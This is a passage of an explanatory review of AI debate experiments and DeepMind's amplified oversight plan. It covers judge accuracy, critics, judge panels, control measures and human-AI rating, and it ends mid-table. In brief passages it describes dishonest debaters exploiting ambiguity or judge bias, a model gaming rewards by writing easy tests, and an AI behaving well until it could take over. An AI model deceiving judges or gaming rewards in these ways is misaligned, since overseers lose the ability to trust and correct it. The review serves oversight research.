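They also calculated two ratings for each debater, one for when it defended the correct answer and one for when it defended the wrong answer. All five debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer. This fits the central claim of debate, but each debater wrote only an opening argument, so none had a chance to refute a lie.

Stronger debaters led to slightly more accurate verdicts on the extractive tasks. On the closed tasks, the debaters' ratings were closer together and the judge's accuracy changed little. Kenton and colleagues suggested that the judge depends more on the debaters when it can't see the text. The advantage of defending the truth grew slightly with the debaters' skill on the extractive tasks but showed no clear trend on the closed ones. Khan and colleagues had found a clearer increase on the science-fiction stories, so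 that result may not apply to other tasks.

The ratings may also partly reflect bias in the judges. Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, and Kenton and colleagues suspected that models prefer arguments written by models from their own family. A debater trained against such a judge could win more often by imitating the judge's style, without making better arguments.

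### Did the arguing itself help?

The researchers changed one part of the set-up at a time to see what mattered. Almost nothing did:

| Change | Effect on the judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One round instead of three | No significant effect |
| One version of each argument instead of the best of four | No substantial drop |
| Showing the judge six worked examples | No consistent improvement |
| Asking the judge to reason before answering | No improvement, and sometimes worse |
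| Letting Bob see Alice's argument before replying | No significant effect |
| Repeating each question with the answers in reverse order | No significant effect |

Kenton and colleagues described the first two results as mildly negative signs for debate as a training method. Picking the most persuasive of four arguments is a very rough substitute for training, which would also make persuasive arguments more common. Based on the ratings, it seemed to make the debaters more persuasive, but it didn't make the judge significantly more accurate. However, the debaters couldn't learn from the judge's verdicts, including the mistaken ones, because Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the arguments by its own ratings of persuasiveness.

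The result for the number of rounds seems more damaging. In a one-round debate, Alice and Bob write at the same time and never see each other's arguments, so they can guess what the other will say but can't point out a specific false statement. If judges did just as well in these debates, they gained little or nothing from the two extra rounds of criticism and reply, which are supposed to expose a liar. Kenton and colleagues hoped that training would teach debaters to use the extra rounds better.

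The effect of step-by-step reasoning was more surprising, because it often improves a model's answers. Kenton and colleagues suggested that weaker judges relied on their own reasoning and ignored the debaters' better reasoning. Judges also tended to favour an answer because of its position, more so in debate than with other methods. Randomising the order kept this bias from favouring either side on average, but did not remove it from individual verdicts.

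The researchers read 24 debates from the closed tasks to see why Gemini 1.5 Pro had picked the wrong winner. Twelve came from the logic task. The judge had made a logical error in 11 of these, and the honest debater had argued badly in the other. The honest debater had often found the exact flaw in its opponent's reasoning, but the judge still ruled against it.

The other 12 came from TruthfulQA and had more varied causes:

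- In six, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer.
- In two, the honest debater argued badly.
- In two, the dishonest debater drew the judge's attention to only part of the question.
- In one, the judge made a logical error.
- In one, the judge needed outside information that it had no way to check.

These 24 cases don't show how often each problem occurs, because the researchers looked only at failures from two tasks. But the logic failures contradict the theory's assumption that a judge can check a single step once a debater points to it. The strongest judge sometimes got steps wrong even though they were simple statements that one thing "is" or "is not" another.

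### How good were the reasons for optimism?

Kenton and colleagues said that debate would have had strong evidence in its favor if it had clearly beaten a judge answering alone or matched a judge who could read the article. They wrote that they had seen neither result, although debate did beat answering without the article on the extractive tasks. They remained optimistic about debate.

One limitation was that the debaters had no training in debate. The theory guarantees accurate supervision only if both debaters have learned to play well by training on the judge's verdicts, so a test without that training can't refute it. DeepMind didn't report its first full debate training runs until 2026. The lack of debate training could also have made debate look better than it was. Developers had already trained these models to be honest, which may have made them poor at defending false answers. A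 debater trained to win might lie more convincingly and cause the judge to make more mistakes. Kenton and colleagues suggested repeating the study with models trained only to be helpful.

Their other reason was that developers had tuned the judges to answer questions and had probably given them little practice at judging debates. Developers often choose training methods by how well they improve scores on standard tests, which consist of direct questions. Kenton and colleagues thought a little training on debates might be enough for debate to beat direct question answering.

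The logic failures give this explanation some support, because a better judge could have used the flaws that the honest debaters found. But showing the judges six worked examples made no consistent difference, and it might have helped if unfamiliarity were the main problem. Six examples are much less than real training, so this result doesn't rule the explanation out.

Training the judge could also improve its score when it answers alone, since a judge that learned to spot a logical error when Bob points to it might also learn to spot it without him. Researchers would then need to show that training raised scores more in debate than in direct question answering. Debate's advantage should be largest on problems where the judge can check a single step but can't find the faulty one by itself. Many of the closed questions were probably too short for this to matter, since a judge could read both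 answers in full.

People might also judge differently from these models. Kenton and colleagues proposed a study with human judges. A key uncertainty for them was whether people could follow and accurately judge a superhuman AI's arguments. Their experiment could not address this because the debaters were far from superhuman at many things.

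## Why do studies disagree about whether debate helps judges find the truth?

Studies of debate disagree mainly because their debaters differed in what they could offer the judge. Debate has helped most when the debaters knew something the judge did not or could catch errors the judge would have missed, and least when the judge could find the answer without them.

Researchers have also used different baselines. Some compared debate with a judge working alone, and others compared it with consultancy. A debate can give a judge useful information and still do no better than consultancy, because a consultant can supply information too.

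Four differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results: whether the debaters had information hidden from the judge, how good the critic was compared with the judge, what the judge already believed, and whether the judge was a person or a model. Each fits only some of the results.

### Who could read the story

The first experiments used questions about science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for either the right answer or a wrong one and to pick up to three short passages as evidence. They asked 194 online workers to choose between the two answers. The workers had 90 seconds with the story, enough to search it but not read it. Sometimes they saw only the story, sometimes they also saw the selected passages, and sometimes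 they saw the story, the passages and the arguments.

The passages made people more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these questions, people scored 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the passages, and 71.7% with both passages and arguments. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the workers said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

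The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so nobody had pointed out the false claims. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They also chose the 16 best judges from a trial and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. The arguments still made no significant difference to the judges' accuracy.

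In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story, only short quotations that the debaters chose. These averaged 3.5% of the story in debates between people. Of the 19 people who debated and judged, 12 were on New York University's debate team. The researchers also tried GPT-4, an OpenAI model, as the debater. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* used a similar set-up with a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument so the researchers could use the most persuasive one.

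| Study | Judges | Debaters | Judge's access to the story | Without arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | People | People | 90 seconds | 73.3% | Not tested | 71.7% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | People | Up to 5 minutes | 74.8% | Not tested | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Quotations only | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
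| Michael and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | Quotations only | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | GPT-4 Turbo | Quotations only | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | GPT-4 Turbo | Quotations only | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In the one-turn and two-turn studies, people who saw no arguments still saw the selected passages. The 54% that Quanta Magazine reported for model judges without debate is their score with consultancy.

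Hidden information explains the largest contrast in the table. Debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points for judges who could not see the story, but it did not help judges who could search it. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the strongest judge was GPT-4 Turbo itself, so the debaters' only real advantage over it was access to the text. This explanation also fits DeepMind's 2024 experiment, in which debate clearly helped only when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not.

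However, hidden information can't explain whether an opponent helps, because a consultant can quote the story too. With GPT-4 arguing, judges started out close to undecided and learned a lot from both debate and consultancy, but they did about equally well in each, so the second debater didn't help. Hidden information also can't explain why debate has sometimes helped judges who could see everything.

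### When the critic is better than the judge

GPT-4 was a poor debater in 2023. It quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition. It was also bad at lying. When it defended the wrong answer as a consultant, with no opponent, it fooled judges 13% of the time, compared with 40% for dishonest human consultants. Adding an opponent helps less when judges can already see through the lie.

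If skill is the reason, better debaters should widen the gap between debate and consultancy. Khan and colleagues found evidence for this. As they selected more persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Michael and colleagues also found that honest debaters might have done better, since they had failed to use important evidence in 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong. But the judges made mistakes too. In 38% of those debates they missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% they ended the debate after one round, before anyone could rebut a lie.

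*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested the critic's skill more directly and hid nothing from the judge. One model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a grid puzzle and argued for its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, decided whether it agreed and gave its reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

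The researchers scored judges separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averaged the two scores (a measure called macro-F1), so a judge could not do well by approving everything. They tested five pairs of models:

| Debater | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Debate's gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
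| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the judge's instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

Debate does not always help when the debater is better at the task than the judge. Qwen3.5-35B solved 13 percentage points more problems than its judge and debate did not help, while Qwen3.5-122B led its judge by less than 9 points and debate did help. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones better predicted whether debate would help. Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic did this better than a judge who saw only the solution. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge.

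The judge also had to check what the critic said, as the judges in the three successful pairs did. Without a critic, the gpt-oss judge worked through the solution itself in 67% to 82% of the cases it judged correctly, depending on the format. With a critic, this fell to between 16% and 31%, because the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

This is the most precise explanation so far, but it is based on five pairs. In both failures the critic had no advantage and the judge stopped checking, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Elasky and colleagues also warn that their test doesn't transfer directly to debates in which researchers assign the sides. The explanation doesn't fit the earliest failures either, since reviewers rated the arguments and counter-arguments in the two-turn reading study above 7 out of 10 on average. The judges in that study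 probably gained little because they had the story.

Where debate did help, it did so mainly by reducing the share of wrong solutions that judges approved, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which used trained debaters, also reports that judges were equally accurate after one turn and two. So far, the experiments support giving the judge a good critic more strongly than holding a long debate.

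### How much does the size of the gap matter?

The judge's own ability matters as well. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) gave models separate Elo ratings as debaters and as judges, and compared both with a rating of general ability. On TruthfulQA, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning debates. Results were similar on the science-fiction stories and a logic test, but on a set of yes-or-no questions, general ability made little difference in either role.

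Engels and colleagues consider this promising because it suggests that a good judge could withstand a very persuasive debater. But a more capable model would probably also answer more questions correctly without the debate, so its higher rating as a judge doesn't show that it learned more from the debate.

They also estimated how well debate would work in a chain, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of three steps that each work 80% of the time would succeed only 51% of the time. They estimated a 51.7% success rate for a chain spanning 400 points of general ability, a gap at which the stronger model would win about 91% of direct comparisons under the usual Elo formula.

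Three other oversight games, including one in which the overseer looks for hidden faults in code, scored between 9.4% and 13.5%. All the rates were lower for stronger systems. These figures come from curves fitted to single games, and nobody has run such a chain. Even so, a method that fails about half the time is far too unreliable for a developer to depend on it alone.

### What the judge already believed

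The judges in the hidden-story experiments had no reason to prefer either answer, so those studies could not show whether debate still works when judges already have an opinion. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), using claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. Each person judged a claim before and after taking part in a debate or consultancy with GPT-4o.

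| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues report that mainstream judges were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Among sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points and not statistically significant. Accuracy rose by about 7 points during debate in both groups, which differed mainly in how they responded to consultants. When a consultant contradicted a judge who had started with the right answer, 60.9% of sceptics kept that answer, compared with 39.5% of mainstream judges.

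Prior beliefs therefore don't explain why debate helped in this study, though the study may not have tested their effect thoroughly. The sceptics were only about two points less accurate than the mainstream group at the start, so their general views had little effect on how they judged these claims. The debaters could also quote scientific sources, which gave the judge new evidence as well as arguments.

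Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, separated people with right and wrong beliefs more sharply. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. A person who thought such aircraft had never existed would probably also get more specific questions about them wrong. About half of the participants held the wrong general belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated a specific question, and each person judged only one debate. The researchers collected 507 judgements in all their experiments with people.

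In the main test, debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy did not help (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The gain from debate was statistically significant, but guessing could explain about half of it. Each question had two answers, so if debate had only made people doubt themselves and pick at random, their accuracy would still have risen to 50%.

The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points around the final 57.6%, so that score alone could have come from guessing. Better evidence comes from a separate group, whose accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the same kind of debate and before they discussed it with others. That gain was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, but 63.0% is clearly better than chance for a group of this size.

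After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some people a different question on the same subject, to see whether their general view had changed. These people scored 58.4%, compared with 50.6% before the debate, but the result was not significantly better than chance. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

Judges' initial beliefs don't explain the main disagreement between the studies. Debate helped undecided judges when the debate gave them quotations from a hidden story, and on COVID-19 it helped judges with both mainstream and sceptical views. Initial beliefs do affect how much a debate can correct, since a judge who is already right 90% of the time can improve by at most 10 percentage points.

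### Are people better judges than models?

Carro and colleagues also had language models judge the same debates. The models in the table received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
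| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of the models started with far better answers than the people, probably because their training data had covered the subjects. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. If so, their result is another case of hidden information, with the facts in the debaters' memory instead of in a document. On this view, people gained more than models mainly because they knew less about supersonic aircraft, not because they were human.

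Gemma 3 4B doesn't fit this account. It is a very small model with much to learn from its more capable critic, Claude Opus 4.5, yet it did no better than chance after the debates. Gemma may have been unable to check the arguments, like the judges that Elasky and colleagues saw relying on the critic's opinion, but nobody measured this.

Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold a true or false general belief, so that some would have a false belief to unlearn. Debate helped some models and not others. Among judges with a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been role-playing.

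Other studies give little evidence that debate helps people but not models. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, accuracy rose with debate from 60% to 88% for people and from 48% to 76% for models, a gain of 28 points for each. On the COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o judged debates about as accurately as people did, at 69.8% against 70.1%. When Rahman and colleagues gave it the personal details and beliefs of their human participants, it scored 78.5%, better than the participants. Models improved in three of the five pairs tested by Elasky and colleagues, and people did not improve in either of the 2022 reading studies.

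Whether the judge is a person or a model therefore matters less than what the judge already knows and whether it can check the debaters' claims. People and models also differ in ways these experiments did not control for, such as how familiar they are with debates.

### Do several judges do better than one?

Like repeated debates, a panel of judges can correct random mistakes but not shared ones. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 65% of the time.

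Carro and colleagues found a gain of about this size with human judges. When they grouped individual judgements and took the majority vote, it was right 43.1% of the time before debate and 62.5% after. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the final figure to 65.3%, because confident judges were more often right. After debate, those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges.

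Discussing a debate did not help people judge it. When groups discussed a debate for 3 to 10 minutes, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another test, people discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the change was not significant.

Discussion sometimes made judges less accurate when all of them were models. The researchers formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and gave some copies a true belief and others a false one. Voting after the debate did not significantly improve accuracy. When the panels had to discuss the question and agree, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

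The copies tended to switch to the majority's answer. When they had to agree, 53.8% of the judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5.1% of those in the majority. Even when they didn't have to agree, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. A developer who used such a panel to supervise training could reward a wrong answer that one of the judges had correctly rejected.

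Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in mixed panels, where the seven judges came from several models and had different personal backgrounds in their instructions. In panels of seven copies of the same model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The researchers changed the models and the backgrounds together, so they can't tell which made the difference. They also did not test voting in mixed panels, although voting had worked better than discussion for people.

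Using seven model judges instead of three made no significant difference to final accuracy in any format the researchers compared. They had given most judges in each panel the same belief, either true or false, and extra judges who share that belief can't outvote it.

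## What is amplified oversight, and where does debate fit in it?

Amplified oversight is Google DeepMind's term for using AI to help people judge an AI's output as well as they could if they understood all the reasons behind it and had unlimited time to think. Debate is one method of doing this, and in April 2025 the company's safety researchers wrote that they planned to work on it more than any other.

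They gave the definition and the plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper of more than 100 pages about preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). By this they meant AI that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The definition applies to one input and the output that the AI gives in response. Human feedback on that output should be as good as it would be if the person:

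1. understood all of the reasons why the AI produced it, and
2. had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision.

Suppose a person has to rate a single move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The move looks weak, but the program may have chosen it for its effect much later in the game. A rater who doesn't know this might mark down a brilliant move, and even one who does needs time to work out whether the idea is sound. A second copy of the program could help by showing the strongest reply it can find, because the rater may recognize a good reply even if they could never have found it.

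The team reached this definition by narrowing a more ambitious goal it calls informed oversight. If people knew everything an AI "knew" when it produced its outputs, and correctly endorsed every one of them, they could rule out misalignment. Amplified oversight aims for this on one output at a time. No real rater has unlimited time, so this is still an ideal, and researchers can't directly measure how close a method comes to it.

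### How the name changed

The team still called this work scalable oversight in July 2024. Kenton and colleagues used the term in the title of their paper on debate experiments, and Bridgers (2024) gave a talk titled *Scalable Oversight* about assisting human raters. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, which the team posted on 20 August 2024, uses the new term and lists amplified oversight as one of the team's three big bets of the previous year and a half. The other two are interpretability and frontier safety, which includes testing models for dangerous capabilities. The team's strategy slides from March 2023 list essentially the same bets under the older term "scalable oversight", so the new name covered work that was already under way. One of the subteams kept the old name.

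The team explained in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* that its goal did not necessarily include supervising large numbers of situations, as monitoring does. Samuel Albanie, who worked on the 2025 paper, gave Filan another reason for the name "amplified oversight" in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*. He said people had used "scalable oversight" for many things, and that the team's meaning was close to the one in the 2022 paper by Bowman and colleagues.

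Amplified oversight addresses the problem Bowman and colleagues described, which is how to supervise systems that may outperform people. It leaves out the cost of supervision, which Amodei and colleagues had in mind in 2016. The 2025 paper deals with cost separately and uses "scalable" for cheap monitoring of many outputs. Otherwise, amplified oversight and scalable oversight differ mostly in name, and Albanie called debate a canonical method for both.

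### Why people would need help

The plan assumes that AI has no "human ceiling", meaning that no fundamental obstacle would stop AI systems built in broadly the current way from exceeding human ability. It gives the example of AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts protein structures and has a much better intuitive grasp of them than any person. If an AI became that much better than people at writing contracts or planning research, people could not supervise it reliably on their own, and supervision would get harder as the gap widened. Even an AI no better than its supervisors could produce far more work than they had time to read.

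The team treats superhuman AI as a serious possibility rather than a certainty, and thinks powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. It therefore prefers methods that developers could add to their existing training at short notice. Debate only partly fits this preference. It uses language models and reinforcement learning, which developers already have, but the models must learn a complicated game over several turns, and a model acting as judge may need a lot of extra training.

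The team still wants people involved in training, testing and monitoring so that the AI reflects their values, but would let AI imitate or take over some of their judgements as trust in it grows. The paper leaves open exactly what people would do.

### How the plan uses these judgements

The plan for training an aligned model has three parts:

- Amplified oversight supplies accurate judgements of individual outputs.
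- Guiding model behaviour means using those judgements to train the model.
- Robust training means finding the situations in which the model needs judging, so that it also behaves well in unusual ones.

Albanie expected amplified oversight to be extraordinarily expensive, so training has to get as much as possible out of each judgement. One common solution is to train a reward model, as in RLHF. Another is to collect more information from each judgement. If a judge spends an hour on a debate and then only says which of two answers is better, the model receives at most about one bit of information, whereas a written correction would provide much more.

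Robust training is necessary because accurate rewards don't guarantee good behaviour everywhere. A model can learn the wrong goal and still behave well throughout training if that goal leads to the same actions there as the right one. The team calls this goal misgeneralisation. Amplified oversight targets a different cause of misalignment, reward hacking. The team had already warned in 2024 that even perfect amplified oversight would not clearly be enough.

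If training fails anyway, the plan relies on security as a backup. Developers would treat the AI like an employee who might be working against the company, limiting its access to systems and monitoring what it does. In its announcement of the paper, Google DeepMind (2025) said a monitor that is unsure whether an action is safe should reject it or flag it for review. Monitors that use little compute could check everything and pass the most suspicious cases to ones that use more, including debates.

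In the online discussion of the paper, a member of the team said that people could hold the debate after an AI agent has acted, as an audit, so the agent would not have to stop work for it. The audit could reveal a dangerous model, but it would come too late to prevent an irreversible action.

### The case for debate

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* builds up to debate in much the same steps as the 2018 proposal, from human ratings to critiques written by a model, then to critiques of those critiques. Before these steps, it adds a simpler case in which software can check an answer and developers can use the result directly as a reward.

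The paper also describes other methods. In iterated amplification, people combine answers to easy questions to build a training signal for harder ones. In recursive reward modelling, developers train AI helpers on simple tasks and use them to help judge harder tasks. Both methods need a good way to break a hard problem into easier ones. In weak-to-strong generalisation, developers instead accept that human judgements will be flawed and change the training so that the model learns what people meant despite their mistakes.

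The team chose to "focus our work most heavily on debate" because its theory lets researchers study some of the problems before superhuman AI exists, and because language models now let them run experiments. The team was also more hopeful about improving human judgements through debate than about understanding generalisation well enough to rely on it.

The experiments alone would not have justified this choice. The team cited mixed results from the reading studies and from its own 2024 experiments. It also cited mostly negative results from an experiment by Rein (2024), in which language models debated computer code before judges who could not program.

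In its 2024 post, the team blamed its disappointing results mainly on the judges, since the debaters' arguments seemed quite good. It was training model judges to imitate human judges better, and planned to train the debaters next. The team could test this explanation, because if better judges and trained debaters still gave no benefit, the cause would probably be something else.

The paper was open about what could still go wrong:

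| Problem | Why it matters for debate | The team's response in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent lying | A liar can call a statement true in one line of argument and false in another | Cross-examination, which makes the debater commit to an answer without seeing the rest of the debate |
| Obfuscated arguments | Neither debater can find the false step | More research on the rules of debate |
| Reasons that are hard to put into words | An honest debater may know the answer but be unable to explain it briefly | No solution yet |
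| Biased judges | A debater can win by appealing to the bias | Avoid the most biased situations, or model the bias and correct for it |
| An unknown future gap in ability | Experiments may not resemble the supervision of superhuman AI | Better tasks, with both people and models as judges |

Two months later, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published prover-estimator debate, a partial answer to obfuscated arguments. A more basic difficulty is that some reasons are hard to put into words. The definition of amplified oversight requires the judge to take account of all the AI's reasons, but debate can help only with those the debaters manage to explain.

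The last problem makes the experiments hard to interpret. Hiding a text from the judge imitates only a difference in knowledge, and a weaker model used as the judge may be unable to follow the arguments. Choosing a task is also difficult, because RLHF may work well enough on easy tasks and current models may debate too badly on hard ones to learn anything.

### Compared with 2022

In 2022, Shah and Irving used debate as one example of agents critiquing themselves. The 2025 paper also puts debate inside a broader category, but names it as the team's main focus within that category. By then, the team also had theorems and experiments of its own.

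Oversight as a whole had become a smaller part of the plan. Amplified oversight takes up about seven of the 38 or so pages on misalignment in the 2025 paper, which also covers monitoring, security and interpretability. By the end of that year, the team was relying on other methods for its near-term safety arguments. Rohin Shah told Wiblin in an interview recorded on 4 December 2025 that, for misalignment and the use of Gemini inside the company, the team would probably argue in the medium term that Gemini is safe because of control, meaning security measures that limit the harm a misaligned AI can do.

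Shah also described a method that avoids one of debate's weaknesses. In the full interview, published by the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he gave the example of a model that writes tests for a program and then writes the program. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model can learn to write easy tests because they help it earn a reward later. The team's alternative, MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), rewards each step only for how useful an overseer expects it to be. The model then gains no later benefit from writing easy tests, even if the overseer would not have noticed the trick.

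Debate depends on somebody noticing the trick and explaining it to the judge. MONA has a different drawback, because the overseer will also fail to reward a brilliant step that they don't understand. Shah suggested combining the two methods by using debate to help the overseer predict which steps will work.

Google DeepMind did not present either plan as a commitment. The 2025 paper calls itself a research agenda, and when Wiblin asked what the team was committing to do, Shah preferred to say "planning".

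### Can tests on current models show that debate will keep working?

One reader of the 2025 paper argued in the online discussion that no result from current systems could convince them that debate would still work for AGI or superintelligence. Even if experiments showed that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, the reader would not expect this to remain true as AI improved.

Shah accepts part of this argument. He told 80,000 Hours that the success of alignment methods on current systems is little evidence that they will work on future ones, because current systems don't yet raise the problems that originally worried him, such as arguments that people struggle to follow. But he thinks researchers can study in advance how hard oversight will be and improve their methods as it gets harder.

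The team's reply depends on an assumption called approximate continuity, which is that general ability won't make large, sudden jumps as long as computing power and research effort increase gradually. If so, a method only has to work on the next few generations of AI at first, not on an arbitrarily capable one, and researchers can test it again before going further. Shah said his team usually plans between three months and five years ahead, and thought it would be "sheer hubris" to claim to have found every problem that superintelligence might bring.

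Progress could still be very fast in calendar time if AI systems start doing most of the research. Filan asked Albanie how testing could keep up. He suggested that, under the plan, developers would have safety measures they expected to work until research effort doubled, and would start looking for the next set once effort had grown by about 30%. Albanie agreed. Filan then supposed that these milestones came every three days, and later every day and a half. Albanie accepted that AI systems would then have to do much of the safety work, and said development would have to stop if developers could not be confident in the result.

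How much debate has to accomplish also depends on how much more the debaters understand than the judge. In the comments on *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a critic imagined an inventor showing your boss a box that supposedly produces electricity forever. You say that perpetual motion is impossible, but your boss doesn't know the physics and is impressed when the box powers a device. A member of the team replied that you could divide your argument into smaller claims, such as that scientists have tested the principle many times, and debate only a claim that the inventor disputes. The critic asked what would happen if the boss could not understand what energy is. The team member did not expect a gap that large if the boss had unlimited time and explanation, and wanted to keep the gap small by using each aligned model to help align the next.

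A real judge has limited time, so debate can bridge only a smaller gap in practice. Aligning models one after another also risks each one passing its faults to the next. One reader of the 2025 paper expected each new model to be no better aligned than the one before. A member of the team answered that alignment could improve or worsen, because a stronger model may be better at finding the situations in which it would misbehave, and developers could use these to train its successor.

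Approximate continuity answers the claim that debate must be proved safe for superintelligence before anyone can use it, but it is a less convincing reason to expect debate to succeed. The assumption is about what models can do, and Shah himself said that a model's tendency to behave badly could change considerably from one version to the next, because small changes in training can have large effects. An AI might also behave well until it was powerful enough to take over, so a series of good test results would not rule out a sudden failure.

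Testing debate will also become harder as models improve. Researchers can check a debate's verdict today because they know the answer or can ask an expert. Once models outperform every expert on a subject, there may be nobody who can check the verdict. Improving models in small steps doesn't remove this problem, and errors can build up over many steps, as in the chains of oversight that Engels and colleagues modelled.

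Irving still saw this as an open question in an interview recorded on 29 June 2026. According to Reed, Irving thinks AI companies' alignment plans might work, but sees no compelling evidence that they will still work when systems go from human-level to superhuman. He wants companies to slow AI development now while researchers try a much broader range of approaches.

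## Can AI help make human raters better judges of AI?

AI assistance made human raters more accurate in Google DeepMind's experiments, but only when the AI showed them evidence without its own verdict. The benefit largely disappeared once the raters had more practice. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) reported these results in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They propose complementarity, where a person and an AI together judge better than either does alone, as a goal for amplified oversight.

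They studied two ways to reach it. The team had already described both in a 2024 post with the same title, by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues. In hybridisation, people and an AI rate separately, and a rule determines whose rating to use in each case. In rater assistance, a person gives the rating after seeing information from an AI. Debate is a form of rater assistance.

### The fact-checking task

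Raters had to check single sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users. A sentence might claim that phosphorus and nitrogen fertilise algae. Three people trained in fact-checking had labelled each of the 1,918 sentences accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

The raters came from Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and were screened for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. They could search the web. In the first experiment, 475 people worked without AI help, and each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average.

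The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on fact-checks written by people. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted attempts, and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining attempts that gave that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 remaining attempts called a sentence accurate, the verdict would be "accurate" with 61% confidence.

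### Letting the AI label what it is sure of

Jain and colleagues first asked whether hybridisation would beat both people and the AI. It worked as follows:

1. The AI rated every sentence, and the researchers calculated its confidence.
2. If its confidence was above a threshold, they used its rating.
3. Otherwise, they used the majority rating from people who had not seen the AI's answer.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an AI is confident about 800 of 1,000 sentences and unsure about the other 200. The table shows how many labels would be right.

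| Who labels the sentences | AI confident (800) | AI unsure (200) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
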